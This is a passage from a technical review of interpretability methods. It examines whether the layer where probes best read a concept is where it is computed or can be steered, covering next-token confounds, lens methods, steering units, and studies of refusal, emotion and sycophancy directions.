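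Two other studies come closer to layer curves. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) compares linear and nonlinear probes with a causal method on small transformers trained on arithmetic, using both the residual stream and what each block adds to it. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) trains transformers on an artificial grammar with known hidden variables. Probe accuracy for the deepest variable levelled off by the middle layer in both a 6-layer and a 12-layer network, so any peak in the second half of the layers would be mostly noise. However, we can know a grammar's variables without knowing which layer of a trained network computes them.

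### The missing test

None of these studies measures how far the peak of a mean-difference curve lies from the known true layer. Measuring this would be feasible even in large models, since *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) injects a signal at layer 0 of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model and reads it with a probe at layer 24.

To test whether the peak marks the true layer, researchers could take ordinary texts, choose half at random, and add a vector to the residual stream at one token position in layer k. Each text would be labelled by whether it received the vector. Because the split is random, wording can't differ systematically between the two halves, and the true onset is k. Researchers would then compute raw length, normalised separation, d-prime, probe accuracy and the calibrated onset at that position, and repeat the test with other texts, vectors and values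 of k. Runs with no added vector would give the false-alarm rate.

If a method locates the signal, its peak should move by one layer whenever k, the layer where the signal is added, moves by one. If activation growth determines the peak, the peak should stay near the last layer wherever the signal is added. The added vector's length should be a fixed fraction of the length of the residual stream at layer k, because otherwise signals added at later layers would be weaker relative to the stream. Some of the added vectors should be random and others should be real mean-difference vectors, which later blocks are more likely to amplify or cancel.

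The token position at which activations are measured needs a separate test. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), the signal enters at one of ten positions, which can be identified from the last token's activations. In every model, the accuracy of this identification rises sharply between two neighbouring layers. A curve measured at the last token would therefore show the layer at which this information reaches that token, not the true layer k.

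A planted vector is added whole at one layer, but a model may build a concept over several layers and use it much later. Testing this case requires a network with a known program, several layers between the one that computes a variable and the one that uses it, and unrelated noise that shrinks between them, as in the restaurant model. The compiled models are safer for testing where a variable is first computed, because training networks like those in *InterpBench* doesn't stop an earlier layer from computing a copy that never affects the output. Those trained networks would still be reliable for testing where the variable is used.

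## Tests for closeness to the output and next-token prediction

Even a method that locates planted signals perfectly could still detect the model's next word instead of the concept. Suppose the model answers "yes" to texts with the concept and "no" to the others. The last layers will then separate the two groups, whatever the concept is, because these layers prepare the next token. If the separation increases towards the end of the network, it may therefore reflect only closeness to the output.

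### How the next word enters a layer curve

Let w_yes and w_no be the unembedding vectors of the two words, and x̂ the normalised residual vector after the last layer. The model scores each word by the inner product of its vector with x̂, so it prefers "yes" whenever

(w_yes − w_no) · x̂ > 0

This direction is already a linear probe. If the model answers 95% of the questions correctly, a probe on the last layer can use the direction to classify 95% of the texts correctly. Researchers who trained such a probe and got 95% would learn only what they could have learned from the model's answers.

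The same argument sets a minimum length for the mean-difference vector. Let g be the difference between the two classes in the model's average lead of "yes" over "no". An inner product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the class means of x̂ are at least g / ‖w_yes − w_no‖ apart, whatever the concept is. For example, if "yes" leads by 4 points on average in one class and trails by 4 in the other, g is 8. If w_yes − w_no has length 2, the class means must then be at least 4 units apart.

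The separation begins at the layer where the model first computes its answer, which can be well before the last layer. Researchers therefore need tests that distinguish the next token from the concept at any layer.

### Swapping the answer words

One test reverses the link between concept and word. In the restaurant model, half of the prompts would ask for "good" after a favourable review and the other half for "bad". If c is the part of the mean-difference vector that follows the review and o the part that follows the coming word, then

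v_normal = c + o

v_swapped = c − o

The average of the two vectors is c, and half their difference is o, so the length of each can be plotted separately across layers. If c is 1 unit long at some late layer and o is 3 units long and perpendicular to it, the ordinary vector is about 3.2 units long, but only c, the 1-unit part, comes from the review.

The calculation assumes that the model represents reviews in the same way under both instructions and always applies the swap. If it sometimes fails to apply the swap, part of o remains in the average. The test can also discard too much, because a model might store its classification at the answer position only as the word it will output. The curve for c would then be flat there even though the model had classified the review correctly.

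Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared a harmfulness direction, computed at the last token of the user's instruction, with a refusal direction, computed at the last token of the whole prompt. Adding either one made chat models refuse harmless requests. They then appended a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual pattern, because harmful requests now call for the affirmative answer and harmless ones for the negative.

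For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than promote refusal words, since it promoted the opposite word. The second result is weaker evidence, because the model would also have kept answering "No" if the refusal direction had no effect on this question.

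### Reading at another token position

Another test measures at a token that is followed by the same token in every prompt, so the model does not need to predict different next tokens there. The last token of an instruction works, because the token after it belongs to the chat template.

Harmfulness and refusal usually occur together, so Zhao and colleagues looked at the exceptions: harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones it had refused. At the last token of the instruction, accepted harmful requests tended to lie closer to other harmful requests, and refused harmless requests to other harmless ones. At the last token of the prompt, a few tokens later, both groups tended to lie closer to requests that had received the same response. A mean-difference vector between harmful and harmless requests can therefore measure mainly harmfulness at the first position and mainly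 whether the model will refuse at the second. Without the exceptions, this difference would have been hidden because both positions would have separated the classes well.

The template tokens also seem to affect whether models refuse. According to the LessWrong post *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a summary of the paper, removing the template tokens after the instruction made models refuse far fewer harmful requests.

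In Marks and Tegmark's patching experiment, the activations at the final position already favoured tokens such as "true" and "TRUE", so their later analyses used activations at the end of the statement instead. For LLaMA-2-13B, they used the full stop in layer 15. They also removed the examples that had prompted the model to reply "TRUE" or "FALSE", so the input no longer called for a verdict.

Activations at an earlier token still depend on the words up to that point. When Marks and Tegmark used the last word of the statement instead of the full stop, the activations sometimes formed clusters by word, such as statements ending in "China", regardless of truth. A direction could also reflect how predictable the text was. For plain statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the statement. For negated statements, the correlation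 was −0.63, because "France" is a likely next word after "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the statement false. A direction that measured only probability would therefore tend to rank false negated statements above true ones. For comparison, Marks and Tegmark also built a set of non-factual texts that ended in either the most likely or the 100th most likely token.

Reading activations at an earlier token can also miss a real concept. The model may combine the evidence only at the answer position, as it might for a question about a whole conversation.

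### Removing output directions and comparing output scores

Researchers can also remove the answer words from the activations mathematically. With P for the projection onto the space spanned by the unembedding vectors of k chosen tokens, the share of the mean-difference vector that lies in that space is

‖Pv‖² / ‖v‖²

For a random vector in d dimensions, the expected share is k/d, or about 0.5% for 20 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. A share of 60% at layer 30 would suggest that most of the separation there reflects prediction of the next token. Researchers can subtract Pv from v, recompute the layer curve and check whether the late peak remains.

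It is hard to choose which tokens' unembedding directions to remove. Removing those for "yes" and "no" leaves "correct", "indeed" and "wrong". Removing those for the whole vocabulary usually leaves nothing, because a model has far more tokens than dimensions. The middle layers may also encode the answer in a form that only later blocks convert into unembedding directions, so the removal would miss it. The test can also remove a concept that the model isn't about to express. For example, a direction for anger may lie close to the unembedding vector of "angry" even when the next word is "the".

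A classifier trained on the model's output scores gives another baseline. If the scores of a few answer words classify the texts as well as the activations do, the probe adds nothing beyond the output. The baseline should use only a few words because the complete list of scores usually determines x̂, so a linear classifier on all of them can match any linear probe on the normalised last layer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) studies the information in output scores and compares it with the information in the residual stream.

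Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the probe reads the output, because a model that interprets a question correctly and gives the right answer will produce the same result. As with harmfulness and refusal, cases where the concept and the output disagree are more informative. If a probe for the correct answer follows the model's answer even when the model is wrong, it is reading the model's answer rather than the correct one.

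Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measure the link to next-token prediction through gradients. A gradient g shows how a small change in the activations would alter the model's error in predicting the next token. For a direction u of length 1, the share of this sensitivity along u is

π = average of (u·g)² / average of ‖g‖²

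Wang and colleagues divide π by 1/d, its average for a random direction, then take the logarithm and subtract the corresponding value for a control task with random labels.

Wang and colleagues used the measure to follow 12 kinds of linguistic information through the training of two Pythia models. After the first few dozen steps, about 90% of the values for the larger model were positive. A positive value is therefore too common to justify dismissing a concept as mere output preparation. They also warn against citing a positive value as evidence that a model uses a concept.

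Early in training, the larger model's predictions came closest to plain word frequencies at step 128 and then moved away from them. Probes could still read word frequency from the activations long afterwards, so the information they could read diverged from the model's output.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to an intermediate layer to show which tokens score highest at that layer. Researchers can plot the score difference between the answer words at each layer alongside the separation between classes. If the classes separate at layer 12 but the answer words' scores diverge only at layer 25, the early separation probably doesn't reflect a preference for those words.

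Evidence from the lens is uncertain because the lens assumes that intermediate layers use the same directions as the last one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows that the lens can systematically favour some tokens until nearly the last layer, as it does in GPT-Neo-2.7B. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) adds that the top tokens in early layers mostly come from outside the 1,000 most frequent ones, probably just because most of the vocabulary does. Even when the lens works, a token that ranks highly at layer 10 can rank lower in later layers, and information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token, as *PatchLens* (2026) points out.

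The tuned lens adds a correction. For each layer, it learns a matrix A and an offset b that translate the activation h into the form used by the last layer:

scores = unembedding × (A·h + b)

The tuned lens's predictions are closer to the model's final ones than the logit lens's are, which makes it a risky test of whether a direction is close to the output. Suppose layer 12 represents only whether a statement is true, and later layers turn this into "yes" or "no". A tuned lens trained on such questions can learn to make that conversion and display "yes" at layer 12. Researchers might then mistake a direction that represents truth for one that prepares the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly warns that the tuned lens mainly shows what the model is likely to predict, and reports evidence that it skips intermediate steps even more than the logit lens does.

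Both lenses can also miss directions that strongly affect the output. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its activations. Few of the tokens obtained by projecting these vectors onto the vocabulary were correct outputs for the task. The tuned lens helped little, with the largest improvement in a Mistral model, where the share of correct tokens rose from 3.4% to 5.3%. This tuned lens could only rescale and shift each dimension, so one with a full matrix might have found more correct tokens.

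### Late layers are not all output

The simplest precaution is to ignore the last layers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) considers only candidate directions from layers l < 0.8L, where L is the number of layers. The stated aim is to avoid directions too close to the unembedding directions. Otherwise, the search might select a direction that merely affects particular opening tokens, such as "I" or "As", rather than a higher-level feature.

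This search rule is sensible, but it uses depth as a proxy for similarity to the output. A search that excludes the last fifth of the network also can't provide evidence that those layers lack the concept, because it can only return an earlier layer.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the relation to input and output directly. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. For each feature, they took the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranked highest. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature which also appear in that list. For the output score, they amplified the feature on the prompt "In my experience," and measured the best-ranked token in the list:

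output score = change in (1 − r/V) · p

Here r is the token's rank, p its probability and V the size of the vocabulary.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Input scores tended to be high and output scores near zero in the first half of the network, and the pattern was reversed in the last third. A feature in layer 8 that responded to "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and almost no output score. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write about hair.

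Output scores rise in later layers partly because of how they are measured. Adding a direction at the end of the network promotes, almost by definition, the tokens that the logit lens assigns to it. But even among features from the later layers, those with high output scores were much better at making the model write the expected words, so depth alone doesn't identify output features. In the middle layers, where many concept curves peak, input and output scores were both low, so the features there may neither record the input nor prepare the output.

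A late rise can also come from the words the model has already read. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained probes on several Llama, Gemma and Qwen models to identify the current input token, not the next one. Accuracy started high in the earliest layers, dropped to its lowest around the middle, partly recovered in later layers, and fell again near the end. If the two classes of text differ in wording, a probe could improve in the later layers because that wording becomes easier to decode again. Comparing the probe's accuracy at each layer with that of a token-identity probe might reveal this, but swapping the answer words would not.

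### The final answer and the next answer mentioned

Distinguishing a concept from the next word is especially important in reasoning texts. When a model writes out its reasoning, it often names several possible answers before giving a final one. Just before each name, its activations have to favour that name. A probe for the final answer may therefore succeed only because the model is about to write that answer, and researchers might mistake this for evidence that the model had already decided.

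In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) separated the two by predicting both from the same activations. Their main task, DecisionDepth, consists of artificial reasoning problems in which every candidate answer appears once in the same role. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of them when it wrote out its reasoning. Han and colleagues took activations at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, using only solutions where it hadn't yet named the right one. They then trained one probe to identify the candidate about to appear and another to identify the final answer.

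The two probes have different chance levels. With K candidates, a guess at the final answer is right 1/K of the time. The next mention is never the correct answer at these positions, so a probe could get 1/(K−1) just by learning to exclude the correct one. The emission gap subtracts the average of each baseline:

gap = [accuracy for next mention − 1/(K−1)] − [accuracy for final answer − 1/K]

| Model and task | Next mention (baseline) | Final answer (baseline) | Gap |
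|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logic puzzles | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) | 0.511 |

Only 61 logic puzzle solutions met the original condition, so Han and colleagues used their planned fallback of also including positions after the model had named the right answer.

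The final answer became readable once the model was about to write it. On DecisionDepth, a probe's accuracy at identifying the answer was 18.2% sixteen tokens before its first mention in the conclusion, 39.3% four tokens before, and 85.7% one token before. Two tokens after the mention, accuracy had fallen to 38.9%. If researchers had tested the probe only one token before the mention, it would have seemed excellent at detecting the model's decision.

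The same pattern appeared before the last layer. In the 32-layer Qwen model, neither target was readable at layer 16. By layer 20, the probe identified the next mention 90.6% of the time, while the final answer stayed near chance at every layer tested. Layer 20 is 63% of the way through the network, so excluding the last fifth of the layers would not have removed this signal.

To check that the probe could detect a final answer at all, Han and colleagues added the embedding of the correct candidate to the activations and retrained the probe. Accuracy rose from 22.1% on the original activations to 97.5% with the full embedding, 31.7% with a tenth of it, and 24.9% with a thirtieth. The original activations therefore probably don't contain a strong signal in the direction of that embedding, but the probe might miss a weak signal or one in another form.

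A second experiment gave the opposite result. Han and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode on, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They used a larger probe that could draw on all the preceding text, and tested it at every point where the next option mentioned differed from the final answer. At layer 22, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 62.8 percentage points, compared with 23.0 for the probe for the next option mentioned.

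The probe for the final answer was 40.2 points above its baseline before the model had referred to any option, so it wasn't just copying an answer that the model had already written. It also followed the model's choice rather than the correct answer. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%. The margins for the final answer and the next mention aren't directly comparable, because the final answer stays the same throughout a solution while the next mention keeps changing.

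The model, the task, the positions and the probe all differ between these experiments, so it is unclear which difference reversed the order. Han and colleagues tried to find out by running both tasks under one protocol, but the probes for the next mention did not train reliably on DecisionDepth. They treat this as a failure of the probes, not as evidence that the information is missing. In an exploratory run on MMLU, the smaller Qwen3.5-4B also showed a stronger signal for the final answer at layer 19, which suggests the larger model was not the only reason for the reversal.

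Han and colleagues also tried to test cause and effect, first by steering the layer-20 activations along the probe's gradient towards a different candidate. As a planned check on the method, they steered at the point where the model was about to write its final answer, but the answer changed in none of 400 cases. Steering at the earlier mentions changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases. Because the method had failed the planned check, they drew no conclusion from it either way.

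The next test replaced the whole layer-20 vector just before one candidate's name with the vector from just before another candidate's name in the same solution. The model then named the second candidate in 70.0% of 397 cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. When the replacement came from another mention of the original candidate, the model still named that candidate 98.2% of the time. Random noise of the same size also had almost no effect. The final answer changed in about 0.5% of cases after the swap and 0.3% without it.

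Han and colleagues do not conclude that the layer-20 vector controls the next mention but plays no part in the decision. The high success rate is close to what one would expect, because a complete vector from just before a name contains what the later layers need to write that name. Han and colleagues also had not decided in advance how small a change in the final answer would count as no effect. The experiment was exploratory, and they say that nothing in the paper shows whether the coming mention influences the decision.

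Wherever a probe for the final answer succeeds, researchers should also train one for the next mention. If the final-answer signal remains after that comparison, closeness to the output in its simplest form can't explain it. Even then, the answer may not be fixed, because a later step could still change it.

### When preparing the output is part of the concept

Information about the coming output can be part of the concept being located, but all of these tests treat it as a confound. A decision to refuse, for example, is partly a decision about what to write, so it would be odd to call an activation pattern a decision to refuse if it had no connection to the reply. A test that removes everything related to the output could therefore remove the concept too.

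In an even clearer case, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. The probe was 93% accurate, compared with 84.7% for a baseline that saw only the last word before the verb. Because the concept is a property of the next word, removing information about that word would make the test meaningless.

Refusal is harder because it involves both a decision and a choice of words. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that an intervention at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B changed some refusals from first-person statements to third-person warnings. This suggests that late layers influence the wording of a refusal, though they may do other things too. In a LessWrong discussion of Zhao and colleagues' work, one reader objected that answering "No" to a question about harm is not the same as declining to answer. The respondent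 acknowledged that a model may have no general concept of declining, only a tendency to write refusal words.

Two comparisons could help distinguish these possibilities. The first would use refusals that begin with different words, or in different languages, and check whether one direction separates all of them from compliant replies. The second would compare refusals and compliant replies that begin with the same word, such as "I can't help with that" and "I recommend starting early", and measure just before that word. A direction that passed both tests would represent more than the next token, even if the separation peaked in the last layers.

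## Interventions at different layers

A direction can pass every test for chance, wording and closeness to the output and still have no effect on the model's behaviour. To find out whether the layer where the concept is easiest to read is also the one that affects behaviour, researchers have to change the activations at each layer in turn and compare the effects with the probe's results across layers.

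Research on editing facts gave an early warning that the layer where something is located might not be the best layer to change it. In causal tracing, researchers corrupt the words that name a subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", then restore the original activations one layer at a time to see which layers bring back the right answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, rewrote facts by editing MLP weights at different layers and found that tracing did not predict which layer was best to edit. This can happen because tracing finds where the model normally carries a fact, whereas an edit can work at any layer from which later blocks will pick up the new fact.

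### Emotions in three multimodal models

The study of emotions by Wang and colleagues, which also supplied the whitening figures, put the same question to probes and steering. At each layer of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, they took the mean-difference vector between samples of an emotion and neutral samples and removed the two directions with the most variance. They rescaled the result to 12% of the length of the residual stream and added it while the model answered neutral prompts. A separate classifier then estimated how likely each answer was to express the emotion. Probes read emotion best at layer 27, the last of the 28 layers (the numbering starts at 0). For joy, the results on 30 prompts were:

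| Layers steered | Change in probability of joy | 95% interval | Change with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | +0.393 to +0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to +0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 | +0.021 | −0.078 to +0.128 | +0.019 |

Wang and colleagues' main finding is that steering in the middle-to-late layers is about 26 times stronger than steering at the most readable layer (0.549 versus 0.021). However, this compares four injections with one. Moving a single injection from layer 27 to layer 18 multiplies the effect by 7, and adding three more layers multiplies it by another 3.6. Wang and colleagues conclude that position matters more than the number of layers, but in absolute terms three quarters of the difference comes from the extra layers. The 26-fold ratio is also very imprecise because the interval for its denominator includes zero. The interval for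 layer 18 only just includes zero.

Their sweep of all 28 layers is better evidence. With one layer steered at a time, 20 prompts and five random seeds, joy responded most at layer 18 (+0.194), anger at layer 17 (+0.079) and sadness at layer 20 (+0.040). Steering had almost no effect in the first six layers or the last three. They then repeated the comparison in two other models, averaging over emotions:

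| Model | Layers | Best layer for probes | Best layer for steering | Correlation between the two curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

Wang and colleagues decided in advance to count reading and steering as dissociated if the correlation between their curves was below 0.30 or their peaks were at least five layers apart. None of the three models met the correlation criterion, but all three met the peak criterion. The conclusion therefore depends entirely on the peaks, which are the least stable part of a curve. In the Qwen model, the steering peak moved from layer 18 to layer 20 when the strength rose from 8% to 12%.

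The Qwen probe had also reached 95% of its best accuracy by layer 20, the best layer for steering, so it was almost as accurate there as at the last layer. Choosing the earliest layer within 5% of the best probe score would have selected layer 20. The curve that peaks at layer 27 shows how well probes trained on sounds or images classify the emotion in texts, and a probe trained on texts might peak elsewhere.

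Wang and colleagues call the steering zone an architectural invariant because all three steering peaks fall between 48% and 74% of network depth. But three layers picked at random would fall within a range that narrow about one time in six. MiniCPM's peak is also doubtful. Steering four layers of that model changed the probability of joy by only 0.022, with an interval that included zero, so its single-layer curve may be mostly noise.

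### Why late edits have less effect

Steering results also depend on how many layers follow the intervention. A vector for joy added after an early layer passes through many blocks that can turn it into a cheerful choice of topic or phrase, and attention blocks at later positions can read it too. If the vector is added after the last layer, it can act only through the unembedding. Probes don't have this bias because they need nothing from later layers. Steering at layer 18 of a 28-layer model therefore leaves nine layers to process the vector, while steering at layer 27 leaves none.

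Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation. Under the logit lens, the emotion word typically enters the model's top 50 tokens at layer 23, and they argue that the model's choice of words is already fixed by layer 27, so an added vector can no longer change it. But an edit at the last layer can easily change the next word if it points in the right direction, as adding enough of the unembedding vector for "wonderful" would. More likely, the mean-difference vector for joy isn't a good combination of unembedding vectors, and no later block remains to convert it into one.

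They also propose a formula for the steering effect at layer L:

steer(L) ∝ max(0, probe(L) − θ) × max(0, L_max − L − τ)

Here probe(L) is the probe's accuracy, L_max is the last layer, and θ and τ are thresholds for accuracy and for the number of remaining layers. The second factor is the depth bias. If accuracy were constant from layer 8 onwards, the formula would predict the strongest steering effect at layer 8 and less than half that effect at layer 18. At the last layer it predicts no effect, however accurate the probe is.

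Wang and colleagues fitted θ and τ to each model separately. The formula then gave the right layer for Qwen (20) and was one layer off for Phi-4 (16 instead of 15), but a formula with two adjustable parameters can easily fit one peak. Its failure on MiniCPM, where it gave layer 10 instead of 19, is more informative.

Early layers can suffer from the opposite problem. Where the classes barely differ, sampling noise makes up much of the estimated vector. For a normalised separation S and n independent texts per class, the cosine between the estimated and the true direction is roughly

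S / √(S² + 2/n)

With 75 samples per class, the number Wang and colleagues had for each emotion, the cosine between the estimated and true directions is 0.95 at a separation of 0.5 but only 0.52 at 0.1. At the smaller separation, an injection of fixed length therefore adds about half as much of the concept to the stream. As a result, a steering curve will partly follow the readability curve even if every layer responds equally to the true direction. Estimating the direction from many more texts would reduce this effect. So would injecting one well-estimated direction at several layers, as researchers did with the layer-28 vector in Gemma-2-9B.

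### What counts as an equal push

Comparing layers also requires a unit of strength. Suppose the residual stream is 100 units long at layer 10 and 400 at layer 30, while the class means are 10 units apart at layer 10 and 80 at layer 30. Three common rules then give quite different pushes, shown here as a share of the stream's length and as a multiple of the gap between the classes:

| Rule | Layer 10 | Layer 30 |
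|---|---|---|
| Add a vector 10 units long | 10% of the stream, 1 gap | 2.5% of the stream, 0.13 gaps |
| Add the mean-difference vector once | 10% of the stream, 1 gap | 20% of the stream, 1 gap |
| Add 12% of the stream's length | 12% of the stream, 1.2 gaps | 12% of the stream, 0.6 gaps |

Layer 10 has a large advantage under the first rule, but layer 30 may do better under the second, even with the same model and directions.

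*How Far Can You Steer?* therefore reports a relative strength alongside the raw coefficient α:

η = |α| · m(ℓ) / r(ℓ)

where m(ℓ) is the average length of the steering vectors at layer ℓ and r(ℓ) is the average length of the stream there. The paper's first scan still uses α = ±1 at every layer, so it favours layers where m(ℓ)/r(ℓ) is high. The finer search partly corrects for this, because it keeps the best strength at each layer.

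Scaling by the stream's length makes the disturbance comparable across layers, but it ignores how far apart the classes naturally are. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found that concept vectors in Qwen3 models were between 12% and 27% as long as the stream. One of their settings added a vector as long as the stream, which is about four to eight times the average difference that the concept's own texts produce. Later blocks then receive inputs unlike those they get from ordinary text, and their response may have little to do with how the model normally uses the concept.

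Bajwa and Poesio avoided this by measuring strength in units of the gap between class means. A coefficient of 1 moves the average activation for texts without the behaviour to the average for texts with it. For a mean-difference vector, this is the same as adding the raw vector once. A raw coefficient is therefore meaningful for such vectors, because it fixes the size of the shift relative to the class gap at each layer, while the size relative to the residual stream varies.

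However, Bajwa and Poesio steered five neighbouring layers at once and added a full gap at each. If the directions are similar and no block removes what earlier layers received, the stream ends up as much as five gaps from where it started. That may explain why, for sycophancy, steering layers 6 to 10 together with the mean-difference vectors moved the model's yes-or-no judgement the wrong way, by 53% of the normal difference between the classes. Those layers had the largest combined effect when steered one at a time at the same strength.

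The text the model wrote moved in the opposite direction, with rated sycophancy rising from about 1 to 9.7 out of 10 and coherence falling to 2.9. The "best steering layer" therefore depends on which outcome is measured, and effects measured at single layers do not necessarily add up. Wang and colleagues also found effects that did not add up, but in the other direction. In 8 of 12 pairs of layers, steering both raised joy by more than the sum of the separate effects.

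Matching the length of two vectors doesn't make them comparable either. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, studied exam questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly in their original wording but not after a rewrite. At the output of one attention block, they added a vector pointing from the reworded question's activation towards the original's. This restored the right answer in 16 of 37 failures. Vectors of matched length from other questions with the same correct letter restored it in 10 of 148 attempts, and random vectors in none of 148. Outperforming a random direction is therefore a weak test for steering, as it was for Henry's ablations.

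Another option is to match side effects instead of lengths. *How Far Can You Steer?* does this for some of its control directions, setting their strength so that they disturb unrelated outputs as much as the real direction does. To compare layers the same way, one could raise the strength at each layer until predictions on unrelated text change by a fixed amount, then measure the effect on the concept.

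### A match in reasoning and a lag in sycophancy

The layer where probes best detect a concept is sometimes also the best one to steer. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, sampled possible next steps in the mathematical reasoning of four Qwen3 models and had GPT-5.6 label which ones made progress. Probes best separated the steps that made progress from those that didn't at about 70% of the depth of the 1.7B model, 60% of the 4B, 70% of the 8B and 80% of the 14B. Steering towards progress worked best at the same depths, measured by the share of benchmark problems that a model solved at least once in four attempts.

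The probes covered only ten depths, so the true probing and steering peaks could be a few layers apart. The best-separated layers also give the cleanest steering vectors, which brings the two peaks closer. The fixed vector length may have done the same. Zhang and colleagues added vectors 0.5 to 1 unit long regardless of layer, which weakens late edits because the residual stream grows with depth. Scaling the vectors to the stream's length might have moved the best steering layer later. Even so, the probe was a good practical guide in all four models. Unlike the emotion probe in Qwen2.5-Omni, it peaked well before the last layer, leaving several blocks to act on the edit.

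In *Gotta Catch them all*, a study of sycophancy, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) found a lag between the layers where personas separate and the layers where removing their directions affects predictions. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it 948 situations involving social pressure and had it respond as a warm, flattering, conflict-avoiding or neutral person. At six layers, they subtracted the neutral persona's activations from those of the three agreeable personas and measured how well the three separated. They then removed each persona's 32 main directions at the last token and measured the change in the next-token predictions. In the table, 0% is the effect of removing random directions and 100% is the effect of zeroing the layer's whole output. The separation score has a maximum of 1.

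| Layer | Separation of personas | Ablation effect, warm | Ablation effect, flattering | Ablation effect, conflict-avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 18 | 0.37 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 22 | 0.27 | 6.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 26 | 0.16 | 3.4% | 1.1% | 4.4% |
| 30 | 0.14 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 34 | 0.14 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Jain and colleagues conclude that the model represents the persona first and acts on it four to eight layers later. They sampled only every fourth layer, so the size of the lag is uncertain. If each curve has a single peak, separation could be highest anywhere from layer 15 to 21, and the ablation effect for the warm persona anywhere from layer 19 to 25, so the two peaks might coincide. For the conflict-avoiding persona, the ablation effect would still peak at least two layers after separation.

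Ablation at layer 18 has little effect, but injection makes the layer look central. When Jain and colleagues added only eight of the directions to a neutral run there, they reproduced 98% of the shift for the flattering persona and 86% for the warm one, though the warm persona's result varied enormously between situations.

Both results can be right. The ablation removed the persona from one token at one layer, but the persona instructions were still in the prompt, so later attention blocks could copy the information back. As with Henry's ablations, ablating at a later layer leaves fewer blocks to restore the information, so the effect would rise after layer 18 even if the model relied on the persona equally at both depths. This can't explain why the effect falls again after layer 22 or 26. By then the model may have turned the persona into preferences for particular words, which lie partly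 outside the removed directions. The logit lens results are consistent with this, since predictions under the personas start to differ from the neutral ones around layer 23.

### A false trend across model sizes

The choice of units, layer and outcome measure can also distort comparisons between models. Wu and colleagues audited 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, testing whether vectors for concepts such as Paris could steer them. They first added the raw vector with the same coefficient at a fixed relative depth and measured the probability of the concept's first token. In the Qwen3 models, the effect rose steadily from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which made steerability appear to emerge with size.

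They then changed the method by scaling each vector to the length of the residual stream, measuring how much it favoured its own concept over a comparable one (such as Paris over Tokyo), and choosing the layer and strength on some of their 24 concepts before testing on the others. Steering still worked at every model size, but the trend with size was no longer statistically significant, with a slope of +0.31 per doubling (interval −0.11 to +0.73).

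The choice of layer and strength greatly affected the share of concepts that passed all their tests. With a fixed layer two thirds of the way through the network and a vector with the same norm as the residual stream, the five models scored 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25%, from smallest to largest. With the layer and strength chosen on other concepts, they scored 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%. A researcher with only the first set of figures might have reported that steering fails in larger models.

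Wu and colleagues say that correcting any one of three choices (the units, the outcome measure, or the layer and strength) removes the apparent rise, but their breakdown only partly supports this. It combines two kinds of unit with two ways of choosing the layer and strength, and all four combinations use the corrected outcome measure. It can therefore show that correcting the outcome measure alone was enough to remove the significant trend, but not that correcting either of the other choices alone would have been enough.

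The estimated slope was still positive, at +0.22 with raw units and a fixed layer (interval −0.02 to +0.62) and +0.31 with both corrected. The raw vectors' share of the stream also went up and down as model size increased, which on its own would not produce a steady rise. The audit is good evidence against trusting the simple recipe, but as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, it does not rule out a moderate upward trend.

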